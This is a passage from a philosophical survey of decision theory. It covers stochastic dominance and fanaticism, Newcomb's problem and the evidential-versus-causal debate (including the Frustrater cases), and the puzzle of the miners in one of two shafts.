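Under Tarsney's more permissive rule, an option is rational if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it. Someone who wants better outcomes has an obvious reason to avoid a dominated option, because the alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of value. Taken alone, neither island dominates the other, because the first offers a far better chance of saving anyone, but only the second offers any chance of saving more than 10. So the rule permits either choice.

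We have already seen that great uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world can make a risky gift dominate a safe one. The same can happen here. Count the value of everything in lives, and let *t* be any target for the total. Reaching the second island lifts the total to the target if the rest of the world falls short of it by no more than 1,200. Reaching the first does so if the rest falls short by no more than 10. The second island therefore offers the better chance of reaching the target if

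0.01 × (probability of a gap of up to 1,200) > 0.99 × (probability of a gap of up to 10).

The first range is 120 times as wide as the second and needs to be only 99 times as probable, which it will be unless the probability is bunched just below the target. Suppose the coordinator's probabilities peak at her best guess about the rest of the world, fall by a constant proportion with each life above or below it, and put 95 per cent of the total within about 9,000 lives of the peak. The wider range is then always more than 99 times as probable, so the second island dominates the first. She must sail there however cautious she is about the total, and this argument does not rely on a long run of similar choices.

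Nine thousand lives is very little uncertainty about the value of the whole universe. Tarsney thinks the right scale is at least a billion lives, since we know little about how large the universe is or how many beings it contains. The shape of the distribution also matters. With a bell curve, however wide, the probability falls away faster and faster in the lower tail, so for very low targets most of the probability of falling short lies within 10 lives of the target, and dominance fails. Tarsney replies that we can't be certain the right distribution has such thin tails. If we give any credence to one with heavier tails, our overall distribution has them too.

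Tarsney uses the story of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, to defend what may seem strange, that distant galaxies should affect what the coordinator ought to do. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Suppose a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a very wide spread. The first option then no longer guarantees 100 happy years. For any number of happy years, including 100, the gamble now gives a better chance of getting at least that many, so Methuselah should take it.

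The box doesn't change how the two options compare in any state, though. Whatever number it adds, the gamble still does better only if it wins, and the second island still has only a 1 per cent chance of being the better choice. Tarsney's argument therefore applies to someone who wants the total to be as high as possible, but not to someone who wants only the best of her options.

### Why tiny probabilities escape

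The same reasoning fails when the gamble has a tiny chance of winning. Under the same distribution, which puts 95 per cent of the probability within 9,000 lives of the peak, the rest of the world may fall short of a target set below the peak. In about 1 in 300 of the cases where it does, the shortfall is less than 10 lives, and a successful trip to the first island makes up the difference. A gamble with an enormous prize can make up the difference in every case, but only if it wins. So if its chance of winning is much below 1 in 300, it can't dominate the first island, however large the prize.

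The threshold falls as the uncertainty grows. When the alternative to a gamble is saving one life for certain, Tarsney finds that the threshold is roughly 1 divided by the width of the narrowest range that contains half the probability. If that range is a billion lives wide, the threshold is about one in a billion. Nick Bostrom has estimated that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. A 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of bringing about that civilisation would be worth 10<sup>22</sup> lives on average, but Tarsney's rule lets us save the one life instead. If the chance were well above one in a billion, the rule would require us to take the gamble.

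An expected value maximiser has no such freedom, because maximising expected value leads to *fanaticism*, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Most people find this absurd, but rejecting it is also awkward. Wilkinson describes an argument by Nicholas Beckstead that starts with saving one life for certain. Surely a 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion would be better. It also seems better to cut that chance by another millionth if the number of lives grows enough. Repeating this step enough times makes the chance as tiny as you like. Anyone who resists this conclusion has to say that at some point a minute drop in probability outweighs any increase in the number of lives.

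In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes fanaticism from the opposite view, that reason sometimes *requires* us to prefer the sure good, however large the alternative prize. The paper extends the question to small *changes* in probability, which are much more common in practice. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than giving a hopeless candidate a tiny chance. Tarsney shows that a general ban on fanatical preferences in such cases conflicts with very plausible principles, including the principle that preferences shouldn't form a cycle. Someone who dislikes fanaticism should therefore hold that reason requires neither the fanatical preference nor its opposite. This fits the stochastic dominance rule, which permits gambles on tiny probabilities without requiring them.

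### What you would choose if you knew more

Wilkinson thinks that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a worse problem. Suppose you hold that some tiny chance of a prize is no better than saving ten people, however large the prize. You are also very uncertain how much value there was in the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley, which nothing you do can affect. With the right kind of uncertainty about this and a large enough prize, the gamble stochastically dominates the safe option, so you must judge it better. But if you spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much value it contained, that value would add the same amount to every outcome, and you would go back to judging that the gamble was no better. You know now that you would reach this verdict whatever you discovered, yet you must judge the gamble better today. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, and concludes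 that accepting fanaticism is less absurd.

One way out is to accept that a known amount of distant value can make a difference. The coordinator who uses square roots does this, since she gambles only if at least 1,150 or so other people are safe. But then what she ought to do depends on how well things went in the ancient world, which Wilkinson also finds absurd.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, challenges the principle behind the argument, which is that if one option would be no better than another given any answer to some question, then it is no better now. Fanatics violate this principle too. Suppose a game tosses a coin until it lands heads and saves 2<sup>*n*</sup> people if that takes *n* tosses. Its expected value is infinite, because each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the sum. A second game uses its own coin and always saves one person more for the same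 number of tosses. The second game stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But an expected value maximiser knows beforehand that, whatever the second game's result, she will prefer the unplayed first game once she learns it, because the result will be a finite number of people saved, perhaps 9 or 1,025. Russell proves that every version of fanaticism that respects stochastic dominance leads to cases like this.

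So fanatics can't use the principle against their opponents. The example also suggests that knowing what you will prefer later doesn't always determine what you should choose now. It would be foolish to pick the first game just because you will prefer it afterwards. Likewise, Methuselah can take the gamble while the box is shut, even if the certain 100 years would look more attractive once the box was open.

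It usually makes sense to defer to a better-informed self because she has a better idea of which option is best. Here she doesn't, because the coordinator learns nothing about whether her ship would reach the second island by studying the Indus Valley. But if that knowledge is irrelevant to how the two islands compare, it is odd for her ignorance of it to decide where she sails. A coordinator who chooses by shortfalls avoids this, because distant value adds the same amount to both options and cancels out. If she wants only the option most likely to be best, she sails to the first island both before and after the research. But with enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, she knowingly takes a stochastically dominated option.

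## The predictor and the two boxes

Unlike the people in most of the cases so far, the agent in Newcomb's problem can tell which option is objectively best. Many philosophers still think she should choose the other one.

An agent has two boxes in front of her, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

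| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

When Robert Nozick brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 1969, he reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on which answer was right. In a review of *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, Spencer cites a later survey in which about 60 per cent of the professional philosophers who took a side favoured two-boxing.

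The agent must value money in proportion to its amount. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) adds that she must care only about the money she gets from this one choice. If she also cares about not missing the best option for its own sake, she faces a slightly different problem.

### Two kinds of expected value

Until now we could speak simply of an option's expected value, because the agent's choice told her nothing about which state she was in. Here it tells her a lot. The *evidential expected value* of an option weights each outcome by her credence that it will come about given that she chooses the option. The *causal expected value* weights each outcome by her credence that it *would* come about if she chose the option. Write *C* for her credence, *V*(*o*) for the value of outcome *o*, and *a* □→ *o* for "*o* would result if she chose *a*". Then:

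evidential expected value of *a* = Σ *C*(*o* | *a*) *V*(*o*)

causal expected value of *a* = Σ *C*(*a* □→ *o*) *V*(*o*)

Spencer and Wells take an option's causal expected value to be the agent's expectation of its actual value as things stand, and its evidential expected value to be her expectation of that value supposing she chooses it.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works through the sums for an agent who is 99 per cent confident that the prediction is correct, whichever option she takes. The evidential expected values are:

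one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

*Evidential decision theory*, on which a rational agent maximises evidential expected value, therefore favours one-boxing. With these prizes, it does so whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05 per cent.

To calculate causal expected value, let *m* be her credence that the opaque box is full. Her choice can't affect the contents, so *m* is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*m* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000. *Causal decision theory*, on which she should maximise causal expected value, therefore favours two-boxing, however good the predictor is.

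### Certain to be best, by exactly $1,000

She doesn't know the actual value of either option, but she can be certain that two-boxing has the higher value, because both boxes together contain exactly $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever is in it. The moviegoer facing the extortionist couldn't reason like this, because paying him would keep her windshield intact.

Because of this certainty, wanting the best option and wanting good results favour different choices, at least for an evidentialist. One-boxing has a shortfall of $1,000 in both states and two-boxing has none, so every shortfall rule that penalises a shortfall of $1,000 favours two-boxing. The earlier proof that minimising expected shortfall is equivalent to maximising expected value assumed that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the option, but in an evidential calculation they do. One-boxing then has the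 higher expected value, by $979,000, while two-boxing has the lower expected shortfall, by $1,000. An evidentialist who counted missing the best option as an extra loss, as we supposed Jill might, would take both boxes only if that loss were equivalent to more than $979,000.

The dispute turns on a principle that Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, state for any view on which options have objective values. If an agent is certain that one option has the highest objective value, it is rationally permissible for her to choose it. This *permission to choose what is certainly best* is modest. It doesn't apply to Jill, who was certain only that drug A was *not* the best. Nor does it oblige anyone to take both boxes, though an evidentialist denies that the agent may even do that. (The miners in one of two shafts raise a separate challenge from the logic of "ought",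 and a parallel principle covers options that are certain not to be better.)

Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, describes another argument for two-boxing, in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes. Russell's two games showed that knowing what you would prefer with more information doesn't always settle what to choose now. But the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to defer to her friend, because she already knows which option is better and by how much, even though only the friend knows how much money is at stake.

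### A morally perfect agent

An evidentialist might not be troubled by someone forgoing $1,000. Schwarz makes the conflict more serious by measuring the outcomes in moral value. Suppose the transparent box contains enough medicine to save 1,000 people, and the opaque box contains either enough to save a million others or nothing. The agent wants exactly what is morally best. Taking both boxes would save 1,000 more people whatever the predictor did, so she knows that she objectively ought to take both. Yet evidential decision theory implies that doing so would be irrational. Schwarz concedes that this isn't a contradiction, but finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do.

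The conflict depends on her being uncertain about what is in the opaque box. If she knew exactly what each option would bring about, both kinds of expected value would plausibly agree. Schwarz also notes that consequentialists naturally use the word "would" when they define the objective ought. They say that an agent ought to do what *would* have the best outcome if she did it, not what *will* have the best outcome if she does it. What will happen if she takes both boxes depends on what we know about the predictor, but an objective ought is supposed to take account of all the facts, including what is already in the box.

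Schwarz thinks the argument also applies to other theories that favour one-boxing, and to moral theories other than consequentialism, since we can restate almost any sensible moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. One reader of Schwarz's blog replied that the problem works equally well in reverse, with a "predictor" who secretly observes the choice and then fills the box. But that is a different problem, because the choice then affects the contents. One-boxing probably would save more people in that version, and causalists can recommend it.

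### The envelope and the two frustrating boxes

The usual argument for two-boxing relies on *causal dominance*. One option causally dominates another if it statewise dominates the other and the agent knows that her choice does not influence which state obtains. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, and on the usual view it is never rational to choose a causally dominated option. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think this principle is false.

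They begin with The Fire, the case of the firefighter who lost her notecard. Averaging over what she has forgotten gives 9 for the middle door and 5 for each of the others, so she should take the middle door. Now suppose the right-hand door also has the best outcome in every state, but she has no time to go through the states and notice this. She should still take the middle door, although the right-hand door causally dominates it.

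Spencer and Wells add a case in which the agent reasons perfectly, to answer the possible objection that decision theory shouldn't have to deal with lost notecards. In The Frustrater, she can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, which a reliable predictor has divided to frustrate her.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
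| Box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Spencer and Wells hold that she must take the envelope, because whichever box she takes will almost certainly be empty. But causal decision theory can't recommend the envelope, whatever her credences are. The two boxes add up to 100 in every column, so their causal expected values also add up to 100. At least one box must therefore be worth 50 or more, while the envelope is worth only 40.

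In everyday life, a commuter might face a similar choice between a ferry and two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. She thinks other commuters reason as she does, so whichever highway she picks will probably be the crowded one. The ferry seems the sensible choice, even though she knows one of the highways would be faster.

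The envelope isn't causally dominated, since either box might contain less than $40. Spencer and Wells turn the case into a counterexample to causal dominance by replacing the envelope with a choice of which hand to use. The agent presses a white or a black button and gets the contents of the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other nothing, and the predictor has tried to put the money in the box she won't choose. She gets an extra $5 for pressing with her right hand. But the predictor scanned only half of her brain, so he is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and 50 per cent reliable about left-handed ones.

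For each button, pressing with the right hand pays exactly $5 more than pressing with the left, wherever the money is, so the right-handed press causally dominates. But a right-handed press brings $15 on average (a one-in-ten chance of $100, plus $5), while a left-handed press brings $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, and so choose a dominated option.

A one-boxer will say that she reasons about Newcomb's problem in exactly this way. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers get rich because they choose in rooms that contain more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that contain $1,000. Left-handers and right-handers choose in rooms with the same amount, $105, so the difference in their winnings has to come from how they choose. The reply has some force, but the left-hander still has to accept that she would have had $5 more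 by pressing the same button with her other hand.

She can't be certain that any one option is the best of the four, though, because she doesn't know which box holds the money, so the permission to choose what is certainly best doesn't apply. If we disable the black button, pressing the white one with her right hand is certain to be best, and Spencer thinks she must then do so. This case led Spencer to reject Alpha, since the left-handed press was permissible until the black button was disabled.

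### Being guided by actual value

Spencer and Wells need a principle that supports two-boxing without implying that the left-hander is irrational. They propose the *guiding rule of actual value*, under which agents "who have stable access to actual value" are "rationally required to choose so ...". An agent has *access* if she is in a position to know that a particular option has the highest actual value. Her access is *stable* if she would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses that option.

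In the three-box case she can't tell whether the $10 is on the left or the right, so she doesn't know which box is best, and the rule doesn't stop her from taking the middle one. In Newcomb's problem she knows that two-boxing is best, and she still knows it supposing she takes both boxes, so the rule requires her to take both.

To show why access must be stable, Spencer and Wells describe an agent choosing one of four boxes in a row. The two middle boxes are transparent and hold $9 each. One of the outside boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. The predictor put the $10 on the far right if he expected her to choose either box on the left, and on the far left if he expected her to choose either box on the right. She believes that she will take the middle-left box, so she believes, correctly, that the $10 is on the far right. If the predictor is reliable enough, she knows this. But if she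 supposes that she will take the far-right box, she must expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells think that she should take one of the $9 boxes, even though she knows that the far-right box holds more.

This example would refute a permission to choose what one *knows* to be best, but not a permission to choose what is *certainly* best. If she were fully certain that the $10 was on the far right, supposing that she would take that box couldn't change her mind, as long as she gave some credence to taking it. It does change her mind, so she was slightly less than certain, though she may still have known where the $10 was.

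The difference between knowledge and certainty also raises a problem for the guiding rule. In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2021) defends the intuitive principle that if you know you will choose an option, and know that it is better than all the others, you may choose it. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, replies with the case of Casey, who must choose between envelopes *c* and *d*. If his fairy godmother predicted that he would choose *c*, she put $1 in *c* and nothing in *d*. If she predicted *d*, she put a larger sum, say $100, in *d* and nothing in *c*. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly. He knows that he will take *c*, though his credence in this is only 0.99.

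Casey therefore knows that *c* holds $1 and that *d* is empty. But the causal expected value of *c* is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and that of *d* is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so causal decision theory requires him to take *d*. Gallow compares this to buying insurance, which can be sensible even if you know that you won't need it.

Spencer and Wells also accept a guiding rule for causal expected value, and their two rules seem to conflict in Casey's case. He stably knows both that *c* has the higher actual value and that *d* has the higher causal expected value. Spencer answers that you can't know that one thing is better than another if you expect the other to be worth more on average. Gallow finds this implausible. Suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall and are almost sure that Emilia is five feet tall, but allow a tiny chance that a ray gun has made her enormous. Her expected height may then be greater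 than Grant's, but you can still know that Grant is taller.

The simplest solution is to state the guiding rule in terms of certainty. If Casey were certain that *c* was better, its causal expected value would have to be higher, so the two rules couldn't conflict. The agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that two-boxing is better, so the revised rule still supports two-boxing.

### Both boxes and the envelope

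Many people share both of Spencer and Wells's judgements, that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in The Frustrater. Evidential decision theory supports only the second judgement, and causal decision theory only the first. A causalist can reject the judgement about the envelope, as James Joyce does. If the agent comes to think that each box is equally likely to hold the $100, each is worth $50 to her and the envelope only $40. But people who take a box nearly always leave with nothing, and no hidden advantage explains why people who take the envelope do better.

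One attempt to get both verdicts uses *ratifiable* options. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The agent takes a ratifiable option if there is one, and otherwise takes the option with the highest evidential expected value. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem. In The Frustrater no option is ratifiable, so she takes the envelope.

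But suppose she must choose one of three shells, A, B or C. If the predictor expected her to take A, then A holds $5 and the others are empty. If he expected her to take B or C, A is empty, the shell he expected her to take holds $9, and the remaining one holds $10. Only A is ratifiable, so a rule that permits only ratifiable options would require her to take A even if she were sure that she wouldn't, and therefore sure that it was empty. Spencer considers this clearly wrong.

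In Spencer's own theory, the agent should maximise the best quantity that can guide her, and that quantity differs between cases. A quantity can guide her only if some option maximises it both now and on the supposition that she chooses that option. In Newcomb's problem, causal expected value can guide her. In The Frustrater it can't, because on the supposition that she takes either box, the other has a higher causal expected value. She then uses a quantity that holds fewer facts about the past fixed and is highest for the envelope.

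In Gallow's theory, she instead compares options in pairs. Supposing she takes a box in The Frustrater, she expects it to hold $40 less than the envelope. Supposing she takes the envelope, she expects it to hold only $10 less than either box. She therefore chooses the envelope, because its expected shortfall is smaller.

In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer test both theories by combining the two problems. First they double the money in the boxes to $200, with $100 in each if the predictor expected her to take the envelope. On Gallow's theory she must now take a box, because if she took the envelope, it would hold $60 less than either box. Yet any box she took would still almost certainly be empty.

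Now suppose she can either take the $40 envelope for free or pay $20 for it. If a second predictor expected her to pay, he added $40 to the envelope and to each box. Paying is like one-boxing. It leaves her $20 worse off whatever the predictors did, but it is a sign that she is in a richer room. With perfectly reliable predictors, the options compare as follows.

| | Evidential expected value | Causal expected value |
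| --- | --- | --- |
| Box A or box B | 0 | For at least one box, at least 60 more than the free envelope |
| Free envelope | 40 | The same in both columns' comparisons: 20 more than paying |
| Pay for the envelope | 60 | 20 less than the free envelope |

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should refuse to pay, and someone who takes the envelope in The Frustrater should avoid the boxes. That leaves the free envelope, which maximises neither evidential nor causal expected value. It doesn't maximise a weighted average of the two either, because paying scores higher if evidential value has more than half the weight, and one of the boxes scores higher otherwise. Gallow's theory favours the boxes. Spencer's favours paying, so this case, which Spencer helped to construct, is a counterexample to it.

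She can't be certain here that any option is best, so none of this counts against the permission to choose what is certainly best. But it does show that a complete theory of rational choice needs much more than that permission.

### Can an evidentialist believe in objective value?

A one-boxer can try to keep the permission by denying that two-boxing is objectively best. Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that objective value might be something other than actual value. An option's *e-actual value* is what the agent would expect it to be worth, supposing she chooses it, if she knew all the facts that her choice gives her no evidence about. Those facts don't include the contents of the opaque box, because her choice is evidence about them. So one-boxing has the higher e-actual value, even if the box is empty.

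Spencer and Wells object that this view gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose that box A in The Frustrater contains the $100. Surely the agent objectively ought to take it, whether or not she can know this, but the envelope has the highest e-actual value. Or suppose that the agent with three boxes thinks she is slightly intuitive, so her credence that the left-hand box holds the $10 rises from 0.5 to 0.51 if she supposes that she takes it. The location of the money then no longer counts as independent of her choice, so the view makes the middle box objectively best even though the right-hand box holds the $10.

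In a later joint paper, *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer argued that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values. They consider three arguments for this and find that two fail. The argument from Newcomb's problem itself fails because an evidentialist can always propose another account of objective value on which one-boxing is best. The other failed argument relies on *expectationism*, roughly the view that a rational agent maximises her expectation of objective value. David Lewis had shown that a view like this conflicts with evidentialism, even if we don't define actual value causally. But an evidentialist can reject expectationism, because she maximises a *conditional* expectation.

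The argument that succeeds is that objective value is always *Newcombizable*. Whatever objective value is, there can be a case in which the agent is certain that one option has the most of it, while evidential decision theory forbids her to choose that option. A simple example shows how this can happen without any mention of boxes or causes. Suppose option X has an objective value of 10 in a good state and 2 in a bad one, while option Y has a value of 9 in the good state and 1 in the bad one. X is certain to be better by 1. Now suppose that choosing Y makes the agent 99 per cent confident that the state is good, and choosing X makes her 99 per cent confident that it is bad. If she values outcomes at their objective value, the evidential expected values are:

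X: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08

Y: 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 8.92

She must therefore choose Y, although she is certain that X is better. E-actual value avoids this result, but only because it depends on her beliefs, which makes it hard to call objective. If she came to think her choice was no evidence about the state, the e-actual values of X and Y would change even if nothing outside her mind did.

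Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to conclude. One is inclined to reject evidential decision theory, and the other to deny that options have objective values. The paper takes no side, but it is easy to guess from their other work that Ahmed is the one who would give up objective values.

Doing so wouldn't stop an agent from caring about how things turn out, because *outcomes* could still be better or worse. She could be glad that John recovered, but she couldn't say that another option would have been objectively better than the one she took. Jill's thought that she should have prescribed B would then not be objectively true, and there would be no shortfalls for anyone to care about. This seems a lot to give up for one-boxing, though a person who has never seen the point of comparing her results with what might have been could give it up more easily.

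### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

The most popular argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers almost always leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers almost always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that we should compare people who had the same opportunities. Among people whose opaque box was full, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose opaque box was empty.

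Ahmed agrees that we should compare people with equal opportunities, but measures opportunities by what an agent's intentions make her expect. If the predictor is reliable but not perfect, everyone who faces the problem has the same opportunities in this sense, and one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer objects that, on this measure, we could improve poor people's opportunities just by deceiving them into thinking hard work would make them rich.

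The argument from riches may also prove too much. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, notes that for almost any two theories we can find cases where one does better on average, and describes a series of choices in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise thinks that evidentialists' success in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because that success doesn't generalise.

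Greene explores the idea of judging theories by how well they serve the people who follow them. Applied to dispositions to choose, this approach favours one-boxing even if both boxes are transparent. The agent would see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and leave the $1,000 behind. An evidentialist would take both boxes, since she could already see what was in them. People disposed to one-box would therefore tend to end up richer than she would, but they would be choosing an option that they could see was worse. It may well be best to be the kind of person who leaves the $1,000, but it doesn't follow that leaving it is best.

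Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend one-boxing in another way in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best outcome. If the predictor computed the same function, a different output would have meant a different prediction. She can accept the permission to choose what is certainly best, because she denies that two-boxing is best. But she must then say that a box filled yesterday would have had different contents if she had chosen differently today.

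Huw Price and Yang Liu raise a similar problem for causalists. If causation depends on an agent's perspective, perhaps one-boxing does cause the money to be there, and even a causalist should one-box. If causation is objective, they find it mysterious that it should have special authority over rational choice. Spencer replies that the authority comes from actual value. If an option's actual value is the value of what would result from choosing it, an agent who knows that one option causally dominates another also knows that it has the higher actual value. This removes the mystery for anyone who cares about actual value defined in this way, though a one-boxer may ask why she should care about it.

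### A bet on the past

A more troubling case, also from Ahmed, challenges the permission without involving a predictor. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and you win or lose money depending on whether the past and the laws of nature determined that you would keep it down. You are certain that the past and the laws determine everything, and that you can't influence either.

| | Keeping it down was inevitable | Keeping it down was not inevitable |
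| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep it down | 1 | −10 |

Raising your arm is better by 9 in both columns. If we hold the past fixed, as the usual account of what would have happened does, you can be certain that raising your arm has the higher actual value. You would still know this on the supposition that you raise it, so the guiding rule of actual value requires you to raise it. Yet you lose $1 if you raise your arm, because then it wasn't inevitable that you would keep it down, and you win $1 if you keep it down, because then it was. Ahmed thinks you should keep it down, and Kment agrees.

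One could try to save the permission by saying that if you had acted differently, the past would have been slightly different while the laws stayed the same. Keeping your arm down would then have the higher actual value. But Kment describes a similar bet about the laws combined with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday. The answer to the question you are betting on stays the same even if we imagine a different past, so the problem returns.

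Kment argues that the $10 prize was never available, because you could win it only by raising your arm when the past and the laws had ruled this out. Kment therefore thinks you should evaluate an option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your choice doesn't affect. This combines the two theories. You calculate the option's evidential expected value assuming that those facts determine your choice, and its causal expected value assuming that they don't. You then average the two, weighting each by how likely you think its assumption is.

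This explains what is wrong with raising your arm, but it also supports one-boxing more than two-boxers would like. Suppose the weights are the agent's credences, and she thinks the predictor is 99 per cent reliable whether or not the past determines her choice. One-boxing then has an expected payoff $979,000 higher if the past does determine her choice, and two-boxing has one $1,000 higher if it doesn't. She should take only the opaque box if her credence that the past determines her choice is above about 0.1 per cent. To resist this conclusion, a two-boxer has to explain why an impossible prize shouldn't count in the bet on the past, while the extra $1,000 should count for someone who may have been bound to leave it behind.

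## The miners in one of two shafts

The agent in Newcomb's problem knows which option is objectively best, and philosophers disagree about whether she should take it. In the miners case, you know much less. You still seem to know one thing you objectively ought to do, but almost everyone agrees that you shouldn't do it.

The miners case began as an example about two people, Whiff and Poof, in a note to Donald Regan's 1980 book. Each can push a button or leave it alone. If both push or neither does, the result is worth 10, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Whiff can also override the buttons, which makes the result worth 9 whatever Poof does. If Poof seems equally likely to push or not, Whiff should override, even though overriding can't be the best act.

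*What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) recast this problem as one about a flooding mine. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and you can't find out which before the water comes. In the version philosophers now use, you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

| Lives saved | Miners in A (credence 0.5) | Miners in B (credence 0.5) | Expected value |
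| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The numbers match those of the three boxes, so the earlier results about shortfalls apply here too. You should block neither shaft unless you are more than 90 per cent sure where the miners are. Parfit calls blocking neither shaft subjectively right but "certain to be objectively wrong". This doesn't trouble him, because although objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal, we can't aim at the truth *rather than* at what we have reason to believe. When we decide what to do, we should therefore aim at subjective rightness.

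### The new puzzle

The case is also a puzzle for logicians. If the miners are in A, you ought to block A, and if they are in B, you ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that you ought to block A or you ought to block B, but in fact you ought to block neither. In response, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, reject *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Anyone who accepts two senses of "ought" can keep the rule, because the premises are true in the objective sense and "you ought to block neither" is true in the subjective sense.

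Muñoz and Spencer describe a new puzzle that arises even if we keep the two senses apart. It goes as follows:

1. You know that one of the two shafts, A or B, is the one you objectively ought to block.
2. Blocking shaft A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking shaft B.
3. If you objectively ought to do something, you objectively ought to do whatever it entails (*upward monotonicity*).
4. So you know that you objectively ought to block a shaft.
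5. If you know that you objectively ought to do something, you subjectively ought to do it (the *Positive Link*).

It follows that you subjectively ought to block a shaft, which is plainly false.

The Positive Link is hard to give up. Sepielli observes that if you are sure you objectively ought to do something, you never need to ask what you subjectively ought to do. In the drug case, one could say that Jill ignores what she objectively ought to do only because she doesn't know which drug is best. In the miners case, you seem to know part of what you objectively ought to do, and you could easily do it. This conflicts with Parfit's claim that we can't aim at objective rightness instead of subjective rightness. But Muñoz and Spencer allow that blocking the empty shaft might not count as doing your duty, just as drinking spoiled milk doesn't satisfy a desire for milk.

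### From shaft A to a shaft

Muñoz and Spencer solve the puzzle by rejecting the Positive Link, so they have to defend upward monotonicity. It is plausible in ordinary cases, since if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. It also follows from the standard account of "ought", on which you ought to do something if and only if you do it in all the best of the relevant possible worlds. If you block shaft A in all of those worlds, you block a shaft in all of them.

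They find more direct support in how people use "have to". "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" implies "You don't have to wear a tie", and it would be absurd to add that you do have to wear a tie. So if you have to wear a tie, you have to wear a tie or a scarf, as upward monotonicity predicts.

Upward monotonicity has two well-known counterexamples. If you ought to post a letter, it implies that you ought to post it or burn it. Perhaps this sounds wrong only because "post it or burn it" suggests that either is acceptable. The second example is harder to explain away. An editor has invited Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepted he would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter conclude that he ought to accept and write the review, but that he ought not to accept.

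Muñoz and Spencer reply that nothing like this happens with the miners. The objective ought concerns what you should do given full knowledge, and if you knew where the miners were, you would block the shaft they were in. Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest working out what you objectively ought to do by imagining an omniscient adviser. An adviser who told you to block shaft A would also be telling you to block a shaft.

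### How you would block a shaft

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks the miners case is exactly like Procrastinate's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes a debate about whether what an agent ought to do depends on how she would freely act. *Actualists* like Chappell think it does, and judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Suppose the miners are in A, so you ought to block A, but you would block B if you blocked either shaft. Then blocking a shaft would kill all ten miners, and you objectively ought not to do it. Since you don't know whether you would pick the right shaft, you don't know that you objectively ought to block one. The puzzle's fourth step therefore fails, and we can keep the Positive Link.

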